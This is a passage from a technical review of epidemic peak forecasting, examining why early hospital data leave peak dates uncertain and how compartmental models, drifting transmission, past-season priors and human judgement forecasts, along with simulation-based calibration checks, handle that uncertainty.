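The neural posteriors are probably broader because of the network's approximation. Bazarova and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the lack of observation noise in the training simulations. That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because without noise only parameter values that reproduce the data exactly should remain, which would make a correct posterior narrower. The MCMC intervals may also have the wrong width, because the likelihood treated successive days' bed counts as independent.

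The study also fitted past data rather than forecasting, as Bazarova and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the four periods contains a peak. Occupancy fell in the first period, rose in the two autumn periods, and fell and then rose in the long one. The results support using the neural method for quick approximate fits, but they don't show whether it would give the same peak dates as MCMC. A broader posterior would probably spread the dates more widely.

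### A good fit does not confirm the parameters

In the long German run, the chains mostly produced similar occupancy curves from different parameter values, so a close fit to the curve is weak evidence that the parameters are right. In the short periods, both methods estimated that people stayed infectious with symptoms for longer in autumn than in spring. Bazarova and colleagues warn against taking this as a change in the disease, since behaviour, hospital practice or faults in the model could also explain it.

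The Scottish model followed critical-care occupancy and deaths closely through two waves, but its posteriors for the incubation and infectious periods were indistinguishable from the priors. It also estimated longer stays in hospital and critical care than expected, which Wells and colleagues attribute to the assumption that lengths of stay are exponentially distributed.

Such errors may do little harm to a forecast for the next few days, because any set of parameters that fits the recent curve will predict similar counts over that period. They matter more for the peak date, which depends on when the curve will bend, because two sets of parameters can produce the same counts so far but bends that are weeks apart.

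## Why early data leave the peak date uncertain

Hospital counts from early in a wave show how large the wave is and how fast it is growing. The peak date depends on how many people the wave can reach and on whether people will change their behaviour enough to stop it, but early counts contain almost no information about either.

### The wave's reach is unknown even if transmission is constant

At the start of a wave almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second SIR equation reduces to

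dI/dt ≈ (β − γ)I

Infections then grow in proportion to e^(rt), where the growth rate r = β − γ does not depend on population size. If a constant share of infections leads to admission, admissions grow at the same rate and contain no information about population size either.

Now compare two waves with the same β and γ, one of which can reach k times as many people. If the larger wave also had k times as many infections today, every term in its equations would be k times as large, and the two waves would peak on the same day. But both have to match the same recent counts, so they have the same number of infections today. The larger wave must first grow by a factor of k, which takes about

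ln(k)/r

days. Its peak therefore comes that much later and is k times as high.

If infections double every five days, the growth rate r is about 0.139 per day. Overestimating the effective population size by a factor of two then makes the predicted peak five days late, and a factor of ten makes it about 17 days late. The forecast of beds needed at the peak would be too high by the same factor, so the error affects the predicted height of the peak much more than its date.

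For example, suppose that R0 is 2 and 1,000 people are infectious today. Kendall's integral then gives approximately

days to the peak ≈ ln(0.87 × Neff/1,000)/r

If the wave can reach 100,000 people, prevalence peaks in about 32 days, at 15,000. If it can reach a million, prevalence peaks in about 49 days, at 153,000.

The number of days to the peak is also inversely proportional to the growth rate r, if the other terms stay the same. With 40 days to go, an estimate of r that is 10% too high puts the peak about 36 days away, and one that is 10% too low puts it about 44 days away. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated epidemics, where models that overestimated growth predicted peaks too early and models that damped transmission too much predicted them too late.

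Early data can hardly distinguish the two populations in the example. With an R0 of 2, the growth rate of prevalence falls from r to r(1 − 2x) once a share x of the population has caught the infection. By today about 2,000 people have caught it, which is 2% of the smaller population and 0.2% of the larger one, so growth has slowed by 4% in the smaller population and 0.4% in the larger. Admissions lag infections by about ten days, or two doublings, so the latest admissions reflect infections from a time when growth had slowed by only 1% or 0.1%.

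The slowdown becomes obvious only shortly before the peak. In this example, the growth rate of new infections falls to half its initial value about nine days before new infections peak. If every admission followed infection by exactly ten days, the growth rate of admissions would also halve about nine days before admissions peaked. The Mexican team's usable admissions data ended a week before the forecast date, so the team would have had about two days of warning.

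### An uncertain R0 matters less than an uncertain population

*A note on tools for prediction under uncertainty and identifiability* (2020) proves that, if transmission is constant, all the parameters of a basic SEIRD model can be recovered from exact records of how many people are infected, recovered and dead. Modellers call this property structural identifiability. Practical identifiability, the ability to estimate the parameters from limited and noisy data, is much harder to achieve.

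Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated an epidemic in a city of 10 million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, giving an R0 of 3. They made 1,000 noisy versions of the data up to the peak, around day 120, and fitted the SIR model to each. The estimates of β − γ varied little, but those of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections a day from the start, so it obscured the early counts.

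In a second setting, the noise was 20% of the number of infected people. With 60 days of data, which covered about half the time to the peak, a standard statistical test had only a 50% chance of distinguishing the true parameters from alternatives with an R0 of about 2.2 or 6.7.

For a given growth rate, the value of R0 makes little difference to the date on which admissions peak. If the SIR equations start from one infection in a city with an effective population of 10 million, with the same growth rate and an R0 of 2.2, 3 or 6.7, new infections peak on days 109, 111 and 114 respectively. Reducing the effective population to one million would bring the peak forward by 16 days. To predict the peak date, a forecaster therefore needs to know the growth rate and the effective population size much more than the separate values of β and γ.

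The estimates of β and γ can be absurd even when the difference between them is reasonable. Melikechi and colleagues fitted the model to New York City's reported cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020, assuming that tests detected 5% of infections. They estimated β at 4.82 and γ at 4.22 per day, which implies an average infectious period of less than six hours and an R0 of 1.14.

The Bayesian study *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) also found that peak timing is easier to learn than R0. In its main simulated outbreak, five days of data made the true growth rate more than 25 times as probable as under the prior. By the time the outbreak peaked, the true peak date and height had become 20 times as probable as under the prior, but R0 and the final size were still poorly identified.

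These results are too optimistic for hospital forecasting. Case and colleagues assumed that the researcher knew what share of the population was infected at the start and how observed counts related to prevalence, which supplies the scale that early hospital data lack. Their figure for the peak date also reflects what a researcher knows at the peak, when a forecast of it is of little use. Slow-growing and mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn about, even though they provided more days of data before the peak.

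Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, looked at how much data each parameter needs before the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is less than ten times the lower end. They fitted several models, including a logistic growth curve with a parameter for the final size, to simulated epidemics. The growth parameters met this standard well before the peak, but the final size generally did so only with data from near the peak or later. In some runs, uncertainty about the final size grew when the curve began to slow, and shrank only after the peak.

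Their study also shows that narrow intervals can be unreliable. With the longest runs of data, 104 of the 135 combinations of model, parameter and noise had intervals whose ends differed by less than about 26%. For 27 of those 104, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, even though each fitted model had the same form as the model that generated the data.

The choice of data series can help somewhat. *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model* (2024) found that incidence data identified the parameters best, followed by prevalence and then cumulative incidence. By analogy, admissions should be more useful than occupied beds, but forecasters cannot determine the size of the susceptible population from either series until the wave has begun to deplete it.

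### Mexico's assumption about population size

Forecasting hospital demand requires an estimate of how many people will eventually need a bed. In the Mexican model this number is roughly Neff × f × g, where Neff = ωN, N is the whole population of the city, f is the share of infections that are severe, and g is the share of severe cases who need a bed. Capistran and colleagues could estimate g from hospital records, which left ω × f unknown. Cases and deaths could be used to estimate the transmission rate early on, but they could be used to estimate ω × f only when the wave was close to saturation.

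Before the first peak, the team therefore had to assume a value, and chose ω = 1 and f = 0.05 after modelling several countries whose first wave had peaked by April 2020. The choice caused a controversy that reached the news media. Once most Mexican cities had passed their peak, the team fixed f at 0.4 and estimated ω. For Mexico City and Cancún, the most probable values of ω × f lay between 0.04 and 0.12. The prior for ω was nearly flat between 0 and 1, so these estimates came mostly from the data.

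Only the lower end of this range agrees with the value of 0.05 that Capistran and colleagues assumed early on, though they consider the assumption confirmed. If the upper end is correct, the true product was 2.4 times the assumed one. With constant transmission and a five-day doubling time, the peak would then have been 2.4 times as high as forecast and six days later.

The bigger problem is that the forecasts used a single fixed value for the product, which left out the uncertainty about it. If it could have been anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, that uncertainty alone would have given a 17-day range of peak dates. The accuracy of the published dates for Mexican cities is a separate question, because transmission there also changed.

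Other models make the same assumption in a different form. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) estimates infections from hospital data by assuming what fraction of infected people are hospitalized and how long after infection. If the assumed fraction is half the true one, the estimate is twice the true number of infections. In a model with constant transmission, susceptible people would then seem to run out sooner, and the forecast peak would be one doubling time too early.

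### When a slowdown does not lead to a peak

In all these examples, the wave peaks because susceptible people run short. In spring 2020, changes in behaviour stopped many waves long before that point. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* that nobody can forecast the peak date precisely in this situation from data collected before the peak.

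Their model adds a compartment C to SIR for susceptible people in confinement. People enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, either because their work requires it or because they stop complying:

dS/dt = −βSI/N − qS + pC

dC/dt = qS − pC

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

The argument begins with the premise that only a small part of the population catches the infection, so the first term in dS/dt is negligible. The share of people who are susceptible and not confined is then

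S/N = (p + q e^(−(p + q)t))/(p + q)

where t is the number of days since confinement began. This share falls from 1 towards p/(p + q). Infections peak when βS/N = γ + μ, and solving for t gives

t_peak = 1/(p + q) × ln[βq/((γ + μ)(p + q) − βp)]

The formula has a solution only if (γ + μ)(p + q) is greater than βp, which is equivalent to R0 × p/(p + q) being below 1. If confinement is too weak to meet this condition, infections settle into slower exponential growth, which continues until the population runs short of susceptible people.

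Growth slows after confinement begins whether or not the condition for a peak holds, so a forecaster cannot conclude from the slowdown that a peak is coming.

We often can't tell from real data which side of the threshold an epidemic is on. Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's diagnosed active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020, along with daily recoveries and deaths. They dated the start of confinement to 11 March, when schools and universities closed. The posterior medians were 0.425 per day for β, 0.021 for γ + μ, 0.062 for q and 0.007 for p. The table shows the formulas' results when p changes and the other three values stay the same.

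| Rate of leaving confinement (p, per day) | Peak in active cases | Active cases on 29 March, compared with p = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 April | 10% lower |
| 0.002 | 12 May | 7% lower |
| 0.003 | 6 June | 6% lower |
| 0.007 | No peak from confinement | – |

After 18 days of confinement, the number of active cases differs by 7% between an epidemic that will peak in mid-May and one that will never peak. Reporting problems alone could easily cause an error of that size. The predicted peak dates also spread out quickly when the parameter p is near the threshold of about 0.0032.

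Confinement produced a peak in only 26% of draws from the full posterior, and in the rest it slowed the epidemic without stopping it. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but this does not show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a probability of 26% are common. The forecast was also closer to a projection, because it assumed that the earlier measures would continue unchanged. But Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks from 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues suggest that this stricter closure may have been important in bringing the epidemic under control.

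The 26% also depends on the priors. Castro and colleagues gave p and q priors they describe as vague, with any value from 0 to 5 per day equally likely. With β and γ + μ at their medians, a peak requires p to be less than about 5% of q, which has a probability of only 2.6% under these priors. The data raised the probability of a peak tenfold, but a prior that gave more weight to most people staying confined would have produced a result above 26%.

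The fitted γ + μ is also odd, because it implies that cases stay infectious for 48 days on average and, together with β, gives an R0 of about 20. This is probably because official records counted people as active cases long after they had stopped infecting others. Castro and colleagues accept that fitted parameters in such models need not match directly measured ones, but γ + μ helps determine whether and when the model peaks, so slow recording of recoveries would affect the forecast.

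They also argue that better data would not remove the problem. To test this, they generated noiseless data from their own model, using the posterior medians as parameters, and fitted the model to the growth phase only. The resulting trajectories still diverged widely. With the true parameters, confinement could not produce a peak, but the posterior probability of a peak was 3%. In both the Spanish and the simulated data, adding more days did not always narrow the intervals.

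This test supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's. The posterior gave 97% probability to the correct outcome, so the data were informative about whether confinement would work. Also, although the data were noiseless, the fitting procedure estimated the amount of noise along with the other parameters, and so allowed for small errors that were not there. The test shows that predicting a precise peak date requires extremely accurate data, which no health authority has during an epidemic.

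### Consequences for other models and for hospital data

A similar threshold exists in any compartmental model in which transmission can fall part of the way towards the level needed for a peak. A forecast from such a model should include the possibility that growth slows but continues. Castro and colleagues point out that some popular alternatives exclude this possibility. Logistic and Gompertz curves, which forecasters fit directly to cumulative counts, always level off, as does a published quarantine model in which nobody leaves quarantine (first row of the table).

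A model with a fixed effective population size also always produces a peak. If the forecaster sets that size too low, the model will forecast an early peak even if behaviour has hardly changed. The certainty that a peak is near then comes from the assumed population size, and a good fit to the growth phase does not support it.

Hospital data may give a better estimate of the growth rate than the Spanish case counts, but they do not remove the threshold. Admissions and cases both depend on the same daily infections, and Melikechi and colleagues point out that any change in the share admitted or the delay before admission can only make the parameters harder to estimate.

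Because hospital admissions lag infections, much of the data collected during confinement reflects infections from before it began. Admissions on 29 March would mostly have reflected infections from around 19 March, eight days into confinement. With the values in the table, new infections on 19 March differ by only 2% between a peak in mid-May and no peak. Diagnosed cases also lag infections, and the confinement model leaves out this delay, so the Spanish fit was probably based on less information about the lockdown than its 18 days suggest.

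### How much forecasters can still say

Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can still give probabilities for different outcomes, as they do for rain, but that these are useful only over a short period. They object to reading a single date off the best-fitting curve. A Bayesian forecast that gives a 26% probability of a peak under current measures, and a wide range of dates if one occurs, is consistent with their argument. Checking whether such probabilities are reliable requires comparing them with many outcomes.

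In the Spanish fits, forecasts were most dispersed for regions close to the threshold. Farther from the threshold, the peak date depends much less on small errors. If nobody left confinement, the formula would reduce to ln(R0)/q, and a 10% error in q would move the peak by about five days. The peak may therefore be fairly predictable under a strict, well-observed lockdown, provided the forecaster knows that people are observing it.

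That kind of knowledge has to come from sources other than the epidemic curve. Castro and colleagues suggest using mobile phone locations to estimate how many people leave confinement, but warn that even with some parameters fixed, the others may still vary enough to fit the same data.

Records of past seasons can help forecast the peak date, but a new virus has none. Henríquez, Báez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Seasonal Peaks of Pediatric Respiratory Infections Using an Alert-Based Model*, predicted the peak in children's respiratory admissions in Santiago about a month ahead, using the usual interval between an early acceleration and the peak. Their estimate of the peak's height became informative only about ten days ahead. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only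 when the data extended slightly past the turning point. The seasonal fall in mosquito numbers from May gave a likely latest date for that turning point.

Outside information helps most when it concerns the quantity that the early data leave uncertain. If transmission is constant, measuring the infectious period precisely would barely change the forecast date of peak admissions. Narrowing the plausible range of Neff × f × g from a factor of ten to a factor of two would cut the range of forecast dates from 17 days to five. An antibody survey could help by estimating the number of infections per admission, but the forecaster would still have to judge how much of the population the wave can reach.

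## Changing transmission, past peaks and human judgement as inputs

When hospital counts are not enough to predict the peak date, modellers can add the dates of government restrictions, the peaks of earlier seasons, or the predictions of people who follow the epidemic. They can also let the transmission rate drift over time without modelling the cause. Each approach makes a forecast possible, but the predicted peak date then depends partly on an assumption that modellers cannot check against the counts in time.

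### Change points at known interventions

Dehning and colleagues let transmission in their German model change three times, once for each round of restrictions. They gave each change point a normal prior centred on the date of the measures, with a standard deviation of three days for the first date, 9 March 2020, and one day for the other two, 16 and 23 March. At each change point, the transmission rate changed linearly to its new value over about three days. Its prior medians were 0.4 per day at the start, then 0.2, 0.125 and 0.0625, so they expected each round to cut transmission roughly in half. The priors were wide enough to allow a smaller effect, or even an increase.

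The prior median for the recovery rate was also 0.125 per day. The prior probability that the transmission rate would be below the recovery rate was therefore 50% after the second round of restrictions and about 90% after the third.

These prior probabilities strongly affect the forecast, because a change takes about two weeks to show up in case counts. On 28 March the data were informative about the first change point only, so a peak forecast made that day would have relied heavily on the 90%. By 1 April Dehning and colleagues had evidence for the first two changes. They predicted the third from a judgement about what a contact ban would do, and later data confirmed the prediction.

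The priors also determine how precise the peak date looks. If the third round of restrictions ends growth, prevalence peaks within a few days of 23 March in nearly every trajectory, because the prior for the date of that change point has a standard deviation of one day.

Even with data up to 21 April, the number of change points was not entirely clear. Dehning and colleagues scored models on how well they predicted days left out of the fit, with lower scores being better. The score was 927 with no change points, 819 with one, 796 with two and 787 with three. The difference between two and three was less than one standard error, because a longer second change could partly replace the third.

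A sudden change in transmission can also create a false peak. In one of their simulations, halving transmission in a single day makes daily new cases fall for a while, although the epidemic is still growing. With their early estimates of 0.41 for the transmission rate and 0.12 for the recovery rate, this change would immediately halve new infections. Infections would then grow by 8.5% a day and pass the earlier maximum after about eight days.

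Something similar happens in the fitted German model. At the second change point, the transmission rate fell from 0.25 to 0.15, which cut new infections by 40%. New infections then grew by only 2% a day until the third change point. With these median estimates, daily new infections were highest around 16 March, while the number of infectious people kept rising until about 24 March. Hospital admissions follow new infections and occupied beds behave more like prevalence, so a change point can separate their peaks by more than a week.

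Dehning and colleagues suggest using the effects of past change points as priors for the effects of later ones that are not yet visible in the data. This is reasonable if people respond to new restrictions as they did to earlier ones, but less so if they have grown tired of restrictions.

### Relaxation days in Mexico

Lifting restrictions can raise the transmission rate and also expose people who had been staying at home. Capistran and colleagues therefore added "relaxation days" to the Mexican model, on which the effective population size can grow as well.

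Suppose R0 is 2 and 60% of the people the wave can reach have been infected. Rt is then 0.8, so the wave is shrinking. If relaxation doubles the effective population and everyone added is susceptible, the susceptible share rises from 40% to 70%. Rt becomes 1.4 and a second wave begins, although β has not changed.

Raising β by 75% without changing the population would also bring Rt to 1.4, so admissions would grow equally fast at first. But with the larger population, new infections equal to 40% of the original effective population would occur before prevalence peaked, compared with 11% with the higher β. Admissions from the weeks just after a relaxation day can show that a second wave has started, but the prior on the new population size largely determines when the model forecasts its peak.

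A forecaster also has to know that a relaxation day is coming. If the model has no relaxation day after the last data point, none of its trajectories will include the second wave that relaxation would cause.

### Transmission that drifts at random

Instead of choosing dates, a modeller can let transmission change a little every day. Gibson, Reich and Sheldon (2020), in *Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, describe MechBayes, a SEIRD model that they used for weekly forecasts of deaths in the United States. Its transmission rate follows a random walk on the logarithmic scale:

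log β(t) = log β(t − 1) + ε(t), where ε(t) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2

A typical daily step is therefore about 20% up or down. The data determine the walk's past path, so nobody has to specify when behaviour changed.

The walk stops at the last data point. MechBayes uses the average transmission rate β of the last 10 days for all future days. If the walk continued for four more weeks, the 95% range for β would stretch from about an eighth of its present value to eight times that value, and the forecast would be nearly useless. Holding β constant avoids this but leaves out any future change in behaviour.

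For a peak date, this is a strong assumption. If Rt is above 1 on the last day of a trajectory, infections keep growing until too few people are still susceptible. If Rt is already below 1, infections are falling, and the only wait before the peak is the delay from infection to hospital or death. Over a few weeks, the share of trajectories that peak therefore mostly measures whether growth has already ended, and is a poor measure of the chance that people will change their behaviour next week.

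How soon a population runs short of susceptible people depends on how many infections have gone undetected. Gibson and colleagues found that their data barely constrained the detection rate, so they used a prior centred on 30%. They note that short-term forecasts hardly depend on this rate, but expect it to matter more as a population approaches herd immunity, which is when a model with constant transmission peaks.

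MechBayes did well at the task it was built for, forecasting deaths a few weeks ahead. From May to October 2020, its forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead missed by an average of 33 deaths per state, compared with 47 for a simple baseline model. Its 95% intervals contained 94.8% of the outcomes. However, these figures are averages over all weeks, and Gibson and colleagues did not score predictions of peak dates.

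The largest errors came from growth that did not last. A four-week forecast for Florida in late July 2020 was too high by 2,861 deaths, because the model had estimated fast growth from recent data and deaths then grew much more slowly. When a model lets transmission vary, anomalies in the data can also distort its estimate of transmission. New Jersey reported nearly 1,600 deaths on 25 June, after it began to include probable COVID-19 deaths. Without a correction, the model would have attributed the jump to a surge in transmission. Gibson and colleagues checked for such anomalies before each forecast and spread the excess over earlier days by hand.

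### Three forecasts around one peak

Robinson, Bisaillon and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Model Calibration Framework for Stochastic Compartmental Models*, show how much a forecast depends on how transmission changes after the last data point. They fitted an SIR model with drifting transmission to active COVID-19 cases in Ontario, not to hospital data. The official count included each person for 14 days after symptoms began, so it is closer to prevalence than to incidence. The count peaked on 12 January 2021, and they made four-week forecasts starting two weeks before the peak, one week before it, and at the peak.

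| Forecast made | Average forecast | What transmission did next |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before the peak | Too low | Rose suddenly for a week |
| One week before the peak | Close over the following week | Stayed level for a week |
| At the peak | Too high | Fell sharply |

The forecast made at the peak overshot even though it had the most data. The one made a week earlier did well because transmission happened to stay level for a week, as the average forecast assumes. Robinson and colleagues point out that their model did not include the Christmas holidays or a province-wide shutdown, both of which fell in this period.

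Unlike MechBayes, Robinson and colleagues' model lets transmission keep drifting during the forecast, so the trajectories spread out around the average. All three sets of trajectories covered what happened, although Robinson and colleagues concede that the model gave the rise and fall a low probability.

The strength of the drift then largely determines the probability of a peak. Robinson and colleagues measure it as the standard deviation of the daily change in β, and test values of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01 on simulated data. If infections are growing by 3% a day and almost everyone is still susceptible, the chance that random drift stops the growth within four weeks is practically zero at 0.001, about 26% at 0.005 and about 57% at 0.01.

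Modellers should therefore estimate the drift from data rather than choose it for convenience. In simulated data with a true drift of 0.005, Robinson and colleagues recovered that value almost exactly. When they fixed the drift at 0.001, the estimated transmission rate changed too slowly to follow the true one, and at 0.01 it was noisy. But a single value describes the average volatility over the whole period, so it will be too small in the week of a shutdown and too large in a month when transmission is steady.

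### Peaks of past influenza seasons as a prior

Seasonal influenza returns every winter, so forecasters know roughly when it peaks and how high. Osthus and colleagues (2017) used this record to constrain an SIR model, a method that Murph and colleagues describe and revise. Osthus and colleagues had found two SIR curves that fitted the early data of an epidemic almost equally well, but whose peaks differed by 30% of the population. No influenza season has peaked anywhere near 30%, so forecasters can use past seasons to rule out the higher curve when the early data fit both.

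Osthus and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the heights and dates of past peaks. They truncated it so that an epidemic had to occur and peak within the 35-week season. The mean peak date was week 17.9 of the season, or late January, with a standard deviation of four weeks. The mean height was 1.4% on an influenza index, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. The index multiplies doctor's visits for influenza-like illness by the share of tests that are positive for influenza. Height and date were correlated at about −0.8, so higher peaks tended to come earlier.

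Each draw from this distribution is a possible peak, which the model converts into a transmission rate and a recovery rate. The model then gives more weight to draws whose curves match the current season's counts. It also lets the epidemic deviate at random from the SIR path each week, so past peaks influence the trajectory but don't fully determine it.

The prior's 95% range for the peak date runs from early December to late March, so it does little to narrow the date directly. Its limit on the peak's height is more informative, because early counts give the growth rate, and a wave growing at a known rate cannot take very long to reach a limited height.

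Murph and colleagues adapted the method to peaks in new cases or new hospital admissions, but tested it on the outpatient index rather than hospital data. Their 2010–11 forecast had a narrower early interval, but they did not score the forecast's accuracy. The ten seasons they used also include 2010–11 and three later ones. If all ten went into the prior, the prior contained information that no forecaster had at the time.

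A new pathogen has no record of past peaks. It can start at any time of year, so "week 18" has no meaning for it, and almost nobody is immune, so old peak heights do not apply. Because of the influenza pandemic, both studies left out the seasons that began in 2008 and 2009. The main American wave of that pandemic peaked in October 2009, more than three standard deviations before the mean date in the prior, so a forecaster who relied on ordinary seasons would have given that date almost no chance.

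For a new disease, forecasters can use data from places where it has already peaked, as the Mexican team did for the share of people who would need hospital care. This assumes that behaviour, immunity and hospital practice are similar in both places, which is much harder to defend than assuming that one influenza season will resemble the last ten.

### Feeding people's predictions into a model

People can consider things that a compartmental model leaves out, such as news of a variant or an approaching holiday. In *Chimeric Forecasting*, McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024) therefore asked forecasters on Metaculus when influenza admissions would peak in the 2023–24 season and how high the peak would be. They collected 696 predictions for ten American states.

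In an earlier experiment, also called *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024), 3,000 people saw simulated hospital admissions from one current and two past seasons and predicted the current peak. A model that included their predictions forecast its date and height more accurately than two control models. Murph and colleagues outline how that model, an SEIR model with a hospital compartment, used the predictions:

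1. Draw transmission and other rates, and the starting numbers, from their priors.
2. Simulate the epidemic and note when new admissions peak and how high.
3. Weight the simulation by the probability that people gave to that peak.

A trajectory's weight depends on both how well it fits the observed admissions and the probability people gave to its peak. If two trajectories fit the admissions equally well, but people gave the first one's peak a probability of 10% and the second one's 2%, the first gets five times the weight.

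For the real season, McAndrew and colleagues gave people's predictions and the surveillance data equal weight. They also treated the predicted date and height of the peak as independent. In the past seasons that Osthus and colleagues used, higher peaks tended to come earlier, so the combined model probably gave too much weight to peaks that were both high and late.

They compared it with the same model fitted to admissions alone. They scored the forecasts using the weighted interval score, which adds up the widths of a forecast's intervals and a penalty for outcomes that fall outside them. Negative values in the table mean a better score than the admissions-only model's.

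| Forecast | Four weeks before the peak | At the peak | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak week: model with people's predictions | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.25 |
| Peak week: people alone | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.91 |
| Peak height: model with people's predictions | −0.86 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| Peak height: people alone | −0.94 | −0.85 | 4.26 |

This gain reflects better accuracy as well as narrower intervals, because a narrower interval improves the score only if the outcome falls inside or close to it. But four weeks before the peak, the combined model and the human predictions alone did not differ significantly on either target, so the improvement at that point seems to have come from the human predictions. The model contributed by turning them into a whole curve of weekly admissions.

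The admissions-only model was also a weak baseline. McAndrew and colleagues explain that without case counts to constrain the number of people still susceptible, its estimates of that number tended to be huge, which led to forecasts of explosive growth. Adding people's predictions corrected this by limiting the height of the peak. A prior from past seasons might have done the same, but their comparison doesn't include one.

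The correction made some forecasts worse near the peak. Just before Christmas 2023, the combined model underestimated the rapid rise in admissions in Texas and Pennsylvania, and the admissions-only model did better over the next few weeks. McAndrew and colleagues consider this minor because most policies take more than four weeks to have an effect, but those weeks matter most to a hospital arranging staff and beds. The researchers suggest giving surveillance data more weight for the first four weeks of a forecast and people's predictions more weight after that.

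People tended to predict peaks that were too late and too high. Their 95% intervals contained the true peak week and height in most states up to ten weeks ahead, but 95% intervals should do so in nearly all states. McAndrew and colleagues also used a model to extend the predictions to the 40 states that people hadn't been asked about. The extended forecasts were about as accurate as the original predictions for the peak week, but less accurate for the height.

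### The Omicron wave in Virginia

In *Utility of human judgment ensembles during times of pandemic uncertainty*, Venkatramanan, Cambeiro and colleagues report a larger exercise that Metaculus ran with the Virginia Department of Health. Between November 2021 and March 2022, 129 people made 8,355 predictions on 60 questions, in six rounds of three weeks. Each round included a question on when reported cases would be highest in the next 12 weeks. The period included the first wave of Omicron, a fast-spreading variant of the coronavirus. Cases in Virginia peaked on 13 January 2022, and the number of hospital patients peaked on 21 January.

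In the first three rounds, the combined forecast predicted the peak date to within about a week but substantially underestimated the peak's height.

The accuracy of the date was partly luck. The first round opened on 12 November, before anyone had identified Omicron, and the median forecast was already mid-January. Venkatramanan and colleagues think forecasters were relying on the previous winter's peak. As Omicron spread, the range of predicted dates narrowed but the median stayed the same, so the forecasters had become more confident in a date they first chose for a different reason. The narrower range was justified here because the date turned out to be nearly right, but one wave is not enough evidence that such confidence is usually justified.

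In the sixth round, the forecast missed by 84 days, the largest error possible. Forecasters expected cases to keep falling, so they put the peak on the first day of the window. Instead, a new Omicron subvariant, BA.2, drove cases up, and the highest value came on the last day, 20 May. Cases may still have been rising then, so that date was not necessarily a peak. The Scottish model had also failed to predict a new wave in September 2020.

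Other comparisons suggest that people's success in forecasting cases may not carry over to hospital data. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* summarises earlier studies in which people predicted COVID-19 cases at least as well as computational models, but did worse on deaths. Like deaths, admissions and occupied beds lag infections, and compartmental models estimate such delays well.

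### How people revise a predicted peak

*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) compared 401 peak-date predictions, made by 39 people in the first three Virginia rounds, with a simple Bayesian model of how people judge the duration of an event. If a wave has already grown for t days, the model rules out any total growth time shorter than t and weights each longer total T by its prior probability divided by T. With a fixed prior, the model's predicted peak keeps moving later as the expected date approaches without a peak.

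The forecasters did not follow this model exactly. When their predicted peak was less than five days away, the most active forecasters tended to move the predicted date later, but by less than a fixed prior would require.

The forecasters also reacted to case counts, which the model does not use. On average, they moved the peak earlier when cases were growing fastest and later when growth slowed. Orr suggests that they may have understood that a fast epidemic uses up susceptible people sooner. Moving the peak earlier during fast growth fits the SIR equations, in which the time to the peak shrinks as the growth rate rises. Moving it later when growth slows is riskier, because growth always slows shortly before a peak, even though slower growth can also mean that the peak is further away. In Virginia, forecasters were pushing the date back in early January, when the peak was only days away.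 Because these patterns come from one wave and six people made a large share of the predictions, they are better treated as hypotheses.

If forecasters base their predictions partly on the surveillance counts, a model that uses both will count some of the evidence twice. Suppose the counts and the forecasters each give a peak date with a standard deviation of 10 days. If the two estimates are independent, combining them reduces the standard deviation to about 7 days. If the forecasters have only read the same counts, the true standard deviation is still 10 days, and a 95% interval that assumes independence will contain the peak only about 83% of the time. Equal weights, as McAndrew and colleagues used, are therefore safest when forecasters have information that is not in the counts.

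## How to tell whether peak forecasts are calibrated

Peak forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the weeks given a 20% chance of containing the peak do contain it. You can check this only by comparing the forecasts with when the epidemics later peaked. Modellers also run two checks that don't need this comparison. Simulation-based calibration tests whether a program computes the posterior correctly, and posterior predictive checks compare the fitted model with the data already used to fit it. A model can pass both and still put most of its probability on the wrong dates.

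### Checking the computation

MCMC chains can agree with each other and still be wrong, for instance because of a mistake in the code. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test on simulated data, for which the modeller knows the truth. For a peak date, it has four steps:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior, solve the equations and note when the trajectory peaks.
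2. Simulate hospital counts from that trajectory up to a chosen day.
3. Fit the model to those counts and take 99 independent draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 trajectories peak before the true date, breaking ties at random.

If the program is correct, the true peak date and the 99 others all come from the same distribution, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. The modeller repeats the steps many times and draws a histogram of the counts. A U shape means the computed posterior is too narrow on average, and a hump in the middle means it is too wide. If most of the counts are high, the program dates peaks too early.

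A single simulation is not enough, because even a correct 95% interval misses one time in 20. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram, so a histogram with 20 bars takes 400 fits. MCMC needed 18 minutes to fit a month of German intensive-care data, and at that speed 400 fits would take five days.

According to *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022), the original test cannot detect a program that ignores the data and returns the prior. The true values in step 1 also come from the prior, so their ranks are still uniform. This error is easy to overlook early in a wave, when the correct posterior for some parameters barely differs from the prior. The remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters, such as the likelihood.

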